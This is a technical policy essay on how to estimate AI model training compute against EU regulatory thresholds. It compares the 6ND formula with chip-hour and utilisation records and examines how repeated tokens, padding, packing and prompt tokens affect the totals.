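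That conclusion depends on the chips having spent all those hours on this one model. The developer may have used some of them for experiments or for running finished models. It could also hide a large run by splitting it between several cloud companies. Some developers own their data centres or have close ties to the companies that do, so the records are less independent. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and the Commission would find it harder to demand records from them.

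### Who prefers which method

Erben and colleagues want developers to make both estimates and report their harmonic mean, though they consider the chip-based method the better basis for regulation. The harmonic mean is always closer to the lower estimate. Suppose the developer in the test case put only its unique tokens into 6ND and got 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, while its chip records gave 2.88 × 10^25. The harmonic mean would be 1.15 × 10^25, still above the threshold but 60% below the correct figure.

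The Frontier Model Forum considers both methods valid but calls the formula based on the model's design "more precise and often preferable". It suggests companies might use chip records for a first assessment, and describes that method as chip-days multiplied by the chip's peak operations, without mentioning utilisation. Taken literally, this would put the test case at 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times too high.

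Epoch AI also prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because it usually has to guess the chips' utilisation. It considers 30% to 50% typical for large training runs. This objection applies much less to a developer's estimates, because the developer has its own records.

The European Commission lets providers choose how to estimate compute, and one of its own examples shows how inaccurate an estimate can be when utilisation is guessed. For a language model with one billion parameters, it multiplies 370,000 H100-hours by the H100's peak performance and an assumed utilisation of 50%, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the 6ND formula, using that much compute would take about 110 trillion tokens, three times the highest token count it gives for any other language model in its examples. The real utilisation was probably much lower, or some of the hours went on other work.

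### How the token count gets back in

Even a developer with complete records has to get the utilisation from somewhere, and it often calculates it from tokens. In the test case, the calculation goes like this:

1. The training software records how many tokens the model processes per second. Spread over all the chips, this is about 165 tokens per second for each chip.
2. The developer multiplies the rate by 6N, which is 2.4 × 10^12 operations per token, so each chip performs about 3.96 × 10^14 operations per second.
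3. It divides this by the peak speed, 989 × 10^12, and gets a utilisation of 40%.
4. It puts 40% into the chip-based formula, which multiplies by the peak speed again.

The peak speed cancels out, leaving tokens per second × seconds × 6N. Since tokens per second × seconds is D, the developer's calculation reduces to 6ND.

Now suppose that 10% of the 12 trillion positions were padding and the software left them out of the rate. The chip-hours don't change, but the utilisation falls, and the estimate falls with it:

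| What the rate counts | Tokens per second per chip | Utilisation | Chip-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every position | 165 | 40% | 2.88 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Positions without padding | 148 | 36% | 2.59 × 10^25 FLOP |

An encoder's compute can be left out of the estimate in the same way. Running the encoder takes up chip time, but if the developer leaves its operations out of step 2, the lower utilisation cancels the extra hours.

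Repeated tokens are harder to leave out of the count, because software that measures speed during training would normally count the fourth epoch the same way as the first. To exclude repeats, the developer would have to divide its 3 trillion unique tokens by the total training time. That would give a utilisation of 10%, which might make a regulator suspicious.

This is the standard way to calculate utilisation. Erben and colleagues themselves define utilisation by the number of tokens processed per second. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) uses the same definition and notes that a simulator can calculate the figure without physical hardware. The European Commission asks for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" but doesn't specify how to measure it. A provider could therefore leave padding out of its utilisation figure and still describe its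 estimate as hardware-based.

### What published utilisation figures count

Recent technical reports differ in what they count. *Innata-0* (2026), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is unusually explicit about this. It describes a robotics model whose training included generating video. The developers used fixed-size batches, so the chips did much the same work however much of a batch was padding. The reported utilisation excludes both padding and recomputation, and is 25.28% for the main model alone and 31.04% with the encoder that compresses the video. For the same chip-hours, including the encoder would raise a compute estimate by 23%, but the estimate would still omit the work spent on padding.

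*CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a set of tests for training systems, calculates the rate for some of its measurements as batch size × sequence length ÷ time per step. This counts every position in the batch, including any padding. Padding can make a large difference in small experiments. *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* (2026) found that removing padding cut its compute totals by a factor of 2.4 to 4.7.

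Utilisation also depends on the period over which developers average it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, calculates utilisation from six operations per active parameter for each token, leaving out recomputation. It gives 21% for steady running and 18% averaged over all the steps executed. Multiplying the total hours by the steady figure would give a compute estimate about a sixth higher than using the average.

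Developers also disagree about how many operations a token takes. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) adds the operations used for attention to the usual estimate of 6N, where N is the number of parameters. For its model, with sequences of 8,192 tokens, this raises the count from 45.0 billion operations per token to 57.9 billion, so the same number of tokens per second gives a utilisation 29% higher. The paper is about training with 4-bit numbers but calculates utilisation from the chip's 16-bit peak, so converting its percentage back into operations requires the 16-bit peak.

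Even specialists can find it hard to tell what a utilisation figure includes. *ForgeTrain* (2026) compares its training software with MindSpeed, an existing system for Ascend chips, but could not verify that the figures for both systems used the same count of operations.

### Reading utilisation from the chip

Nvidia's chips have counters that record the share of clock cycles in which their matrix-multiplication units are busy. Pedersen and colleagues multiply that share by the ratio of the chip's actual clock speed to its maximum. This gives a utilisation figure that doesn't depend on the number of tokens or parameters. The counters include any padding the chips process.

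Pedersen and colleagues compared this figure with the one reported by the training software in 608 jobs. The averages were almost identical, at 25.0% and 25.1%, but the two figures for a single job differed by 6.2 percentage points on average. The large jobs that matter most for the thresholds agreed better, with an average difference below 5 points for each job size from 768 chips upwards. That can still be a meaningful error when utilisation is only about 25%.

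The comparison also exposed mistakes in the software. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported a utilisation of 54.27%, while the counters showed 25.58%. The model compressed its vectors from 2,048 entries to 512 before part of the calculation, but the software treated them as full length and overstated the operations about threefold. A chip-based estimate using the reported figure would have been more than twice as high as one using the counters.

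However, counters include recomputation, which the Commission exempts. In another job, the software reported 26% and the counters 34%, mostly because the software had left out recomputation. Including it raised the software's figure to 33%. The counters measured what the chips did more accurately, but the original 26% was closer to what a provider would have to report.

If the developer of the test case had recomputed nearly all its activations, the counters would give a total of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer would have to subtract a quarter of that to get back to 2.88 × 10^25. The counters don't show which operations were recomputation, so the developer would have to calculate the amount to subtract from the model's design and training settings.

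The counters also include a kind of padding that even a perfect count of token positions would miss. Chips multiply matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill any incomplete blocks with zeros. Pedersen and colleagues found that this added 2% to 3% on average for large matrices whose dimensions suited the blocks, and up to about 9%. This is small compared with recomputation.

Shared chips are a more basic difficulty. According to Erben and colleagues, current tools can't measure each program's utilisation when several run on one chip. If a developer trains one model and evaluates another on the same chips, the counters combine the two. The developer could run exempt work on separate chips, but moving data between them might slow training. Erben and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to exempt specific techniques. The Commission's guidelines exempt several, including evaluations and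 the training of reward models, so chip records are harder to use on their own.

Epoch AI found that software profilers, which estimate operations by following the model's calculations, can be very inaccurate, so they aren't a dependable substitute. Some profilers count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, while chip manufacturers usually count them as two when stating peak speed. Mixing the two conventions would halve the calculated utilisation.

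To estimate compute independently of the token count, a regulator would need the counter readings and enough detail about the training run to subtract exempt work. The European Commission doesn't require either method. A provider close to the threshold has little reason to choose the counters, because they include padding and recomputation that its own software may leave out.

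## Repeated data: tokens in the dataset or tokens seen

If D is the size of the dataset, 6ND counts repeated tokens only once, so the result is too low by a factor equal to the number of epochs. That factor is four in the test case and 164 in one of the Commission's examples. This error is hard to make when estimating compute from chip records.

### Model G

In its guidelines, the European Commission describes "Model G" as a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs. It multiplies the last two numbers to get about 10 trillion training tokens, and 6ND then gives about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is above the 10^23 line for general-purpose models. With only the 61 billion unique tokens, the calculation would be

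6 × (2.6 × 10^9) × (6.1 × 10^10) = 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP,

which is less than a hundredth of the threshold.

The Commission doesn't name the model, but the figures match those of Meena, a Google chatbot. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) gives 2.6 billion parameters, a dataset of 61 billion tokens, 164 epochs and about 10 trillion tokens "including repeated ones".

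If Model G is Meena, 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP may be too high for a reason unrelated to epochs. One part of Meena processes the conversation so far, and another generates the reply. Each token goes through only one part, but 6ND multiplies every token by the parameters of both. Each part takes up to 128 tokens, and if both are full, the true compute is roughly half, or 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

The number of training steps is also unclear. Adiwardana and colleagues describe 30 days of training at about one second per step, which roughly fits 10 trillion tokens. But they also mention 738,000 steps for a model with the same test score as their best one. At 4.2 million tokens per step, that would be only 3.1 trillion tokens, or 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Either correction would put the model below 10^23, but still at least 50 times above the figure based on unique tokens. A regulator with the training log could quickly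 check the number of steps.

### How the two counts get confused

Public statistics often give the size of the dataset. Our World in Data's chart *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, based on Epoch AI's data, measures training data size by counting each unique example once, even if the model trains on it many times.

The error comes from putting the chart's number into 6ND and leaving out the epochs, which Epoch AI's own compute formula includes. The unit can also cause errors, because the chart's subtitle gives the unit for language as words, while its notes say that text models might count tokens. Meena's dataset, for example, has 40 billion words but 61 billion tokens.

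Technical reports can use the same wording for the size of the dataset and the length of the run, so a reader has to look further into each paper to tell which is meant. Adiwardana and colleagues write that Meena was trained "on 40B words", which is the size of the dataset. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *Agaram 2.5B*, write that they trained their Tamil model "on 50 billion tokens", which is the length of the run.

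Several recent reports avoid the problem by giving both numbers:

- *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model with about 20.1 billion unique tokens and roughly 42 billion "update tokens", or about two epochs.
- *Placement Is Free, Composition Is Not* (2026) gives 42.1 billion unique tokens and 144.2 billion "token-samples". It also lists an earlier blend of 90 billion tokens, which the developers drew from the same sources, so adding it to the 42.1 billion would count some text twice.
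- *Daedalus-150M* (2026) gives 16.9 billion unique tokens and a training budget of 59.9 billion. The developers capped each source at four epochs. Without the cap, a source of about 400,000 tokens of everyday conversation would have had to fill 2% of the run, which means repeating it about 3,000 times.

The last case also shows that "3.5 epochs" is only an average, since developers often repeat some sources more than others.

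### When the dataset is larger than the run

Using the size of the dataset can also make the compute figure too high. OpenAI's GPT-3 is the best-known example. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), its five sources held 499 billion tokens in total, but training stopped after 300 billion. The developers sampled the sources at different rates:

| Source | Tokens | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
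| Common Crawl (filtered web pages) | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3.4 |

So GPT-3 saw less than half of its dataset, but it saw Wikipedia more than three times. If no text was repeated within the two partly used sources, the model saw about 238 billion different tokens. With 175 billion parameters, 6ND is 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP if D counts all the tokens in the dataset, 3.2 × 10^23 if it counts the tokens processed, and 2.5 × 10^23 if it counts the different tokens seen. "Unique tokens" could mean either the tokens in the dataset or the different tokens seen, so a rule that used the term would need to define it.

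The gap between dataset size and tokens seen can be wider today because open datasets have grown. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes language models trained with a public dataset of 6.35 trillion tokens. A run of 2 trillion tokens uses about 0.3 epochs of each source, and no data repeats until a run reaches 4 trillion tokens. Calculating compute for the 2-trillion-token run from the dataset's size would more than triple the figure.

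The table compares the models for which both numbers are available. The last column is also the factor by which the true value of 6ND differs from the value calculated using the number of tokens in the dataset.

| Model | Tokens in the dataset | Tokens processed | Processed ÷ dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SwaFlow* | 6.35 trillion | 2 trillion | 0.31 |
| GPT-3 | 499 billion | 300 billion | 0.60 |
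| *Manacá-1B* | 20.1 billion | 42 billion | 2.1 |
| *Placement Is Free, Composition Is Not* | 42.1 billion | 144.2 billion | 3.4 |
| *Daedalus-150M* | 16.9 billion | 59.9 billion | 3.5 |
| Meena | 61 billion | 10 trillion | 164 |

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Its model, Soofi S, trained on 20 trillion tokens from a pool of 23.1 trillion in its first phase. In the second phase, it trained on 6.6 trillion tokens from a pool of 6.3 trillion, so it began to repeat the pool. The pool sizes aren't counts of unique tokens either, because Droste and colleagues had already multiplied each source's token count by the number of epochs they planned for it.

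The number of tokens processed comes directly from the training settings. Each step covered 3,072 sequences of 8,192 tokens, and the first phase took 794,728 steps, which makes 19,999,984,975,872 tokens. The pool sizes for the first two phases are approximate because they come from descriptions of public datasets, whose developers may have counted tokens with other tokenizers. The dataset count for Manacá-1B is also an estimate, based on about four characters per token. Developers who report unique tokens instead of tokens processed are therefore often giving a rough number in place of an exact one.

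The total of 26.68 trillion tokens for Soofi S leaves out 0.3 trillion from a final stage whose results the team discarded. Counting every token processed would raise the total by about 1%.

### What counts as unique

Whether a token counts as unique depends on how the developer looks for repeats. The web pages in SwaFlow's dataset come with marks on passages that also occur elsewhere, but the developers left those passages in. They appear in 14.3% of documents and make up 1.63% of the text. A developer could defensibly remove either the marked passages alone or every document that contains one. If the test case's dataset were similar, the first method would lower its unique count by 49 billion tokens, and the second could lower it by about 430 billion.

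Rephrased text is harder to classify as new or repeated. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, had a small language model rewrite each document up to 16 times, for instance as a list of questions and answers. They class these rewrites with repeats as "derived" tokens, because the information comes from the original. But the wording is new, so a search for duplicate passages might not detect them. Suppose the developer in the test case trained once on 3 trillion original tokens and once on each of three rewrites of the same length. It could then claim 12 trillion unique tokens, compared with 3 trillion if it had used the same compute to train on the originals four times.

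Counting only unique tokens would therefore give rewrites full weight and repeats none, although repeating may help larger models more than rewriting does. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, Qin and colleagues found that rewriting helped more than repeating for models below about 50 million parameters, but that repeating helped more above about 190 million. By extrapolation, they expect rewriting to become ineffective from about 7 billion parameters. They rewrote the text with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters, so better rewriting might change that.

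Developers can repeat text without repeating the exact token sequence. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models with a tokenizer that split the text slightly differently in each epoch, so a word might be one token the first time and two the next. Varying the splits made the models worse over four epochs and better over eight or sixteen. It also increased the number of tokens processed, because the altered splits use more tokens.

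### What a repeated token is worth

The capability argument could at most justify counting repeated tokens for less than new ones. Researchers have measured how much less repeated tokens improve a model, usually by comparing the loss on text the model hasn't seen.

The standard reference is Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters. They gave one copy of the largest model 178 billion different tokens and another copy 44 billion tokens four times over. The second copy ended with a loss only 0.5% higher. From all their runs they fitted a formula for the amount of new text that would have had the same effect:

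effective tokens = D_u × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−r/15))],

where r is the number of epochs after the first. For small r this is close to D_u × (1 + r), so the early repeats count almost in full. As r grows, the total levels off at 16 times the unique tokens. In the test case r is 3, and the formula gives 11.2 trillion effective tokens out of the 12 trillion processed. Each repeated token is worth about 0.91 of a new one on average.

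Later studies estimate that repeated text is worth less, particularly for larger models or many epochs. Chai and Xiong measured this most directly. For each model size, they trained on different amounts of new text and recorded the loss. They then trained the same model on repeated text and looked up how much new text would have given the same loss.

In one of Chai and Xiong's runs, a model with 59 million parameters trained on 25 billion tokens twice. Its loss matched what they would expect from 46.2 billion new tokens. The second epoch therefore added the equivalent of 21.2 billion new tokens, so each repeated token was worth 21.2 ÷ 25, or 0.85, of a new one. Such estimates are sensitive to small differences in loss, because loss changes very little at the end of a long run. A shift of 0.002 bits per byte, which Chai and Xiong treat as too small to be meaningful, would have put the value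 anywhere between 0.63 and 1.12.

Their main experiment covered five model sizes from 23 million to 361 million parameters, with between 5 and 300 training tokens per parameter and up to 16 epochs. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. The average value of repeats then fell with each further epoch, and reached one half after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs, where D includes the repeats. The test case has 12 trillion tokens for 400 billion parameters, or 30 per parameter, so the formula gives about six epochs. The measured values were somewhat lower for similar ratios, at four to just over five epochs for 20 tokens per parameter. With four epochs, the test case should still be on the right side of one half.

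Model size matters more when the dataset stays the same. Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion unique tokens for four epochs. The average value of a repeat was 0.81 for a model with 59 million parameters but only 0.59 for one with a billion. However, the larger model had one unique token per parameter, and the test case has 7.5. If the value of a repeat depends on that ratio, it should be between 0.59 and 0.81 for the test case.

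Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the decline as overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training text so closely that it gets worse at predicting other text. They trained models with 15 million to a billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. In their formula, repeats reduce the loss as much as new text would, but they also add a penalty. In the simplest version, the penalty is proportional to

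extra epochs × parameters ÷ unique tokens.

At some point the penalty outweighs the benefit, and further epochs make the model worse. Chai and Xiong also saw this in 21 of the 80 repeated-text runs that they could compare with a single epoch on the same text. Those 21 runs ended with a higher loss, and in all of them the quantity above was about 4.8 or more. In the test case it is 3 × 0.4 ÷ 3, or 0.4.

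The penalty also depends on weight decay, a common training setting that limits overfitting by pulling parameters towards zero. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times the usual level cut the penalty by about 70%. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so their values may be too low for developers who use it.

All of these models are very small by current standards. The test case has about 1,100 times as many parameters as the largest model in Chai and Xiong's main experiment. Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm that their formula holds for the largest models. Chai and Xiong measured only loss, and a repeat could be worth more or less for a particular skill, such as recalling facts, than it is for loss.

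### Does a discount rescue the unique count?

At an illustrative value of 0.8, the 9 trillion repeated tokens in the test case count as 7.2 trillion new ones. Adding the 3 trillion unique tokens gives 10.2 trillion, and 6ND then gives 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still far above 10^25.

The main challenge to this conclusion comes from Qin and colleagues. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that repeated tokens are worth less when models are larger or have more unique tokens per parameter. Their formula has the same shape as that of Muennighoff and colleagues, but replaces the fixed 15 with a number that depends on both factors. For the test case, that number is about 0.42. However long the developer trained, the repeats would never be worth more than 0.42 × 3 trillion, or about 1.3 trillion new tokens. Averaged over 9 trillion repeated tokens, each is worth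 at most about 0.14 of a new token.

Here is the test case under each assumption:

| Basis for the value | Average value of a repeated token | Effective tokens | 6ND with effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every token in full | 1 | 12 trillion | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, formula | 0.91 | 11.2 trillion | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Illustrative value | 0.8 | 10.2 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 |
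| Chai and Xiong, billion-parameter model | 0.59 | 8.3 trillion | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Qin and colleagues, extrapolated | 0.14 | 4.3 trillion | 1.02 × 10^25 |
| Count only unique tokens | 0 | 3 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 |

Even under the extrapolation, the model exceeds the threshold, but only by 2%, and a slightly lower value would put it below. Neither I nor a regulator should rely heavily on that 0.14.

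 The formula comes from models at least 670 times smaller, and small changes in it have huge effects at this distance. One of its exponents describes how fast repeats lose value with model size. Moving that exponent alone to either end of its 95% confidence interval changes the value from almost zero to 0.53. (This overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because Qin and colleagues fitted the exponent together with the other constants.)

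Chai and Xiong also dispute the method. Qin and colleagues infer the value of a repeat from a formula fitted to all their runs, and small errors in the fitted loss can become large errors in that value. When Chai and Xiong fitted the same kind of formula to their own runs, its typical error was 13%, compared with 3% for a formula with a separate penalty. They also found that repeats became more valuable as the number of tokens per parameter increased, whereas Qin and colleagues found the opposite. The two teams used different amounts of weight decay, which may explain part of the disagreement. Training a very large model twice, once with repeats and once without, would settle it, but nobody has published that experiment.

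A discount makes more difference to Model G. By the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, 164 epochs count as at most 16 times the unique tokens, or 976 billion. That gives 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the 10^23 line. The later epochs may have harmed the model, since the overfitting measure above comes to about 7, and Adiwardana and colleagues noticed that their model could overfit. So someone who wants compute to track capability could reasonably object to the Commission's figure for Model G. But the discounted figure is still 16 times the figure from counting only unique tokens.

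A discount would also be hard to turn into a rule. Chai and Xiong found that models did much worse when they saw the same block of text many times in a row than when the repeats were spread over the whole run, even though the token counts were identical. Code lost its value faster than prose. To apply the right discount, a regulator would need to know the order of the data, the mix of sources and the weight decay. The regulator would also have to choose a formula while researchers still disagree about whether repetition raises or lowers a token's value.

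The researchers who study these discounts use effective tokens only to predict how good the model will be, and they count every repetition when they calculate compute. Muennighoff and colleagues define D in 6ND as the number of tokens processed, and Qin and colleagues add the repeated tokens to the unique ones before multiplying by 6N.

Counting only unique tokens would also remove any limit on the length of training. A developer with 4 trillion unique tokens could train a 400-billion-parameter model for two epochs or for twenty, and would report 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP either way.

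## Padding, packing and tokens without a training target

Padding usually doesn't improve a model, unlike repeated text, which usually does for at least the first few epochs. The chips may still process padding, depending on how the software arranges documents into batches.

### Batching documents of different lengths

Suppose a developer has four documents of 300, 500, 700 and 1,200 tokens, or 2,700 in total. The model takes its input in windows of 2,048 tokens. The simplest software gives each document its own window and fills the rest with padding. The chips then process 8,192 positions (4 × 2,048), and 67% of them are padding.

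Packing reduces this waste by putting several documents in one window. The documents of 1,200 and 700 tokens fit in one window and the other two fit in a second, which makes 4,096 positions, of which 34% are padding. The share is still high because the developer has only four documents, whereas a real dataset has millions that can fill the gaps.

Developers can also drop the fixed window and pad each document only to the length of the longest one in its batch. This works best if they first sort the documents by length, so that short ones aren't batched with long ones.

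Some software avoids padding by joining the documents end to end and recording where each one starts and stops. The chips then process only the 2,700 real tokens. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, a 2026 paper on Italian medical text, describes training this way with FlashAttention 2, a widely used program for calculating attention.

| How the developer batches the four documents | Positions processed | Share that is padding |
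|---|---|---|
| One document per 2,048-token window | 8,192 | 67% |
| All four padded to 1,200 tokens | 4,800 | 44% |
| Packed into two 2,048-token windows | 4,096 | 34% |
| Sorted, then padded in two pairs | 3,400 | 21% |
| Joined without padding | 2,700 | 0% |

A reported count of 2,700 tokens equals the number of positions the chips process only in the last case. With one document per window, it omits two-thirds of the positions, so 6ND underestimates the compute by a factor of three.

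Variable lengths also change how a developer calculates D. Multiplying batch size, sequence length and number of steps works only if every batch has the same number of sequences, all of full length. *NSP* (2026), which describes a system for training on documents of very different lengths, defines a batch by the number of tokens each chip can take. Some batches may not reach that limit, so the developer has to add up the tokens processed in each step.

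### How packing works

*PRISM* (2026) describes a common packing method, called best-fit decreasing:

1. Split any document that is longer than the window.
2. Sort the pieces from longest to shortest.
3. Put each piece in the window where it leaves the least free space.
4. If it doesn't fit in any window, start a new one.

In the example, the 1,200-token and 700-token documents go in the first window, which leaves 148 positions free. The 500-token document does not fit in that gap, so it starts the second window, and the 300-token document goes there too.

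A cruder method is to join all the documents into one long stream and cut it every 2,048 tokens. This leaves almost no padding, but it cuts documents in two. If the four documents came in order of length, with one separator token after each, the first cut would fall 545 tokens into the longest one. The model would then process the rest of that document without its beginning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using best-fit packing for 8,192-token windows to reduce such cuts. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model with 70 billion parameters, found that best-fit packing lowered the loss for the same model and data, though it added a few padding tokens.

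Separators add very little to D. The web pages in K2-V2's dataset average 544 words, so one separator per page would add less than 0.2%, or at most about 22 billion of the 12 trillion tokens in the test case. Separators are also useful, because a model that learns to predict them learns where a text should end. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), on training models to write code, reports that mixing two end markers led to answers that never stopped or broke off in the middle of a function.

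Long documents can raise or lower D. If the developer discards the text that doesn't fit in the context window, those tokens are in the dataset but never reach the model. In fine-tuning, K2-V2's developers skipped any sample longer than the window. The method in *PRISM* splits a long document into pieces that can overlap. A 3,000-token document split into two pieces that share 100 tokens takes up 3,100 positions, and the chips process all of them.

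### Attention between packed documents

Packing puts unrelated documents side by side, and attention normally lets the model use one document to predict the next, even with separators between them. Krell, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination*, cite earlier results for RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, in which mixing documents lowered test scores by 0.35% on average. They prevent this with a mask that sets attention between different documents to zero.

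The chips may calculate the masked attention anyway. In the packed window with documents of 1,200 and 700 tokens, comparing each token with itself and every earlier position takes about 2.1 million comparisons in each layer. Only 966,000 of those are between tokens in the same document. Software given the document boundaries can skip the rest. A plain implementation might compare every position with every other, which takes 4.2 million comparisons, and then discard more than three-quarters of the results.

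None of this changes D, and 6ND leaves out attention. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) counts attention separately for each type of mask for this reason. The omission is minor in short windows. *Apertus* (2025) reports 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP for a 70-billion-parameter Swiss model trained on 15 trillion tokens in windows of 4,096, using a script that counts all the major operations. 6ND gives 6.3 × 10^24, about 7% less.

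Masking matters much more in long windows. Suppose the developer of the test case used windows of 131,072 tokens, each packed with 128 documents of 1,024 tokens. Attention would add 67% to the 6ND figure if the chips calculated it across the whole window, but only 0.5% if they skipped attention between documents. The two runs would have the same D and very nearly the same final parameters.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports a saving of this kind for the next version of the Swiss model. With masking between documents, training in windows of 131,072 tokens took roughly as much compute as training the first version in windows half that length. A developer whose software still calculates the masked comparisons could argue for leaving them out of the count because, like padding, they don't affect the parameters.

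### How much padding training runs contain

The best-known measurements come from Krell and colleagues at the chipmaker Graphcore, who studied the Wikipedia data used for BERT, an early Google language model. At a window length of 512, 4.17 billion of the dataset's 8.33 billion tokens were padding. Shorter windows had less padding, about 17% at a length of 128. The highest share they measured was 89% of positions, in a small set of single sentences for testing grammar.

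They also found that packing methods differ a lot in how much padding they leave. Adding documents to a window in the order they arrived still left about 22% padding. Their best method left 0.3%, although it put no more than three documents in a window. The reports on several well-known models, including GPT-3, mentioned packing but didn't give the share of padding that remained.

Padding is a much smaller issue in pre-training today, because processing it would take so much compute that no developer would choose it over packing. If a web page of 544 words is about 725 tokens, giving each page its own 8,192-token window would multiply the compute by about 11. In the test case, that would raise the total from 2.9 × 10^25 to more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

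Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller, so waste costs less in total, and the examples vary more in length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives rules of thumb for this stage. The table sets them beside measurements:

| Source | Training | Padding without packing | Padding with packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krell and colleagues | BERT pre-training, windows of 512 | 50% | 0.3% to 22% |
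| *K2-V2* | Fine-tuning, windows of 65,536 | Over 95% | Under 0.004% |
| *CodeForge-MA* | Fine-tuning, windows of 2,048 | Probably over half | Under 4% |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | Fine-tuning in general | 50% to 80% | 5% to 15% |

The "over half" for *CodeForge-MA* is an inference from speed, since packing more than doubled the number of useful tokens processed per second.

Packing, a single software setting, can greatly reduce the number of positions that chips process. K2-V2's developers fine-tuned the model on about 10 million documents, going through the dataset three times. Packing kept the total below 100 billion positions, whereas giving each document its own 65,536-token window would have brought it to about 2 trillion, compared with 2.7 trillion tokens for all of the model's mid-training, the stage between pre-training and fine-tuning.

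Developers sometimes have good reasons not to pack. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes experiments that used packing in mid-training but not in the final fine-tuning, because packing would have changed which examples the chips processed together and the researchers wanted a fair comparison between models. The windows at that stage were only 1,280 tokens long, which limited the waste from padding.

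Sequence lengths may be most uneven in reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own answers and a few can be very long. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the example of a batch with sequences of about 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. If the software pads them all to 32,000, 54% of the positions are padding, which the paper rounds up to about 60%. This example is only an illustration, and measured padding shares for reinforcement learning are hard to find.

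Apart from padding, long answers also waste time by leaving chips idle until they finish. *RollPacker* (2025) describes a system that schedules the longest answers together so that they don't delay the others. In rounds without the longest answers, training ran 2.1 to 3.6 times faster than with a standard system. An idle chip processes no positions, so the delay adds to chip-hours and lowers utilisation but leaves D unchanged.

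### Why prompts are different from padding

When developers compute the loss only on the model's answers during fine-tuning, neither the prompt nor the padding has a training target, but the prompt still affects what the model learns.

When a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the model needs information from the token "Australia" to predict the answer, "Canberra". Attention carries that information forward to the position where the answer begins. If the prediction is wrong, the backward pass follows the same route in reverse and computes how the vector for "Australia" affected the error and how the parameters that produced that vector should change. The prompt's positions therefore contribute to the parameter update even though the developer never scores the model's predictions there.

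A small part of this work has no effect, because nothing uses the prompt's own vectors after attention in the last layer has passed on their information. A model with 400 billion parameters and vectors of length 16,384 has about 124 layers, and the unused work is all in one of them, so it is less than 1% of the total.

Padding normally doesn't affect any scored prediction. Most language models predict each token only from earlier ones, so padding at the end of a document can't influence predictions for the real text. If the padding comes first, the software has to mask it to exclude it from those predictions.

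Prompts count under the test Erben and colleagues propose, but masked padding doesn't. Prompts also count under the European Commission's narrower definition, because they directly contribute to parameter updates.

Counting only target tokens can leave out much of the computation in long conversations. K2-V2's developers split each conversation into several samples, one for each of the model's answers, with all the earlier turns included. Suppose a conversation has four rounds of 500 tokens, half of them written by the model. The samples are 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens long, so the chips process 5,000 tokens. If the developer scores only the last answer in each sample, 1,000 of those are target tokens.

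### When padding has a target

Diffusion language models are an exception to the usual treatment of padding. They start with a block of hidden tokens and fill them in over several steps, so they can work on the end of an answer before the middle is finished. Developers often train them to predict the padding after an answer, which teaches them how long the answer should be.

Padding affects these models' parameters, sometimes for the worse. *Dream-Coder 7B* (2025) reports that padding contributed too much to the loss and made the model's output unstable, so the developers cut some of the padding from their training examples.

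*Rainbow Padding* (2025) fine-tuned two diffusion models with the same settings, changing only the padding. One version repeated the usual end marker, and the other cycled through seven different padding tokens. The second version did better on every benchmark when the models generated answers of up to 1,024 tokens. Since the choice of padding changed how capable the models were, a developer couldn't leave padding out of reported compute on the grounds that it teaches nothing.

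### The Apertus loss rule

Developers sometimes remove targets from ordinary text too. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure the EU requires, says that about every 50th token in Apertus 1.5's pre-training data has no target. This is meant to stop the model from memorising long passages word for word. The model still uses these tokens to predict later ones, but it isn't trained to predict them.

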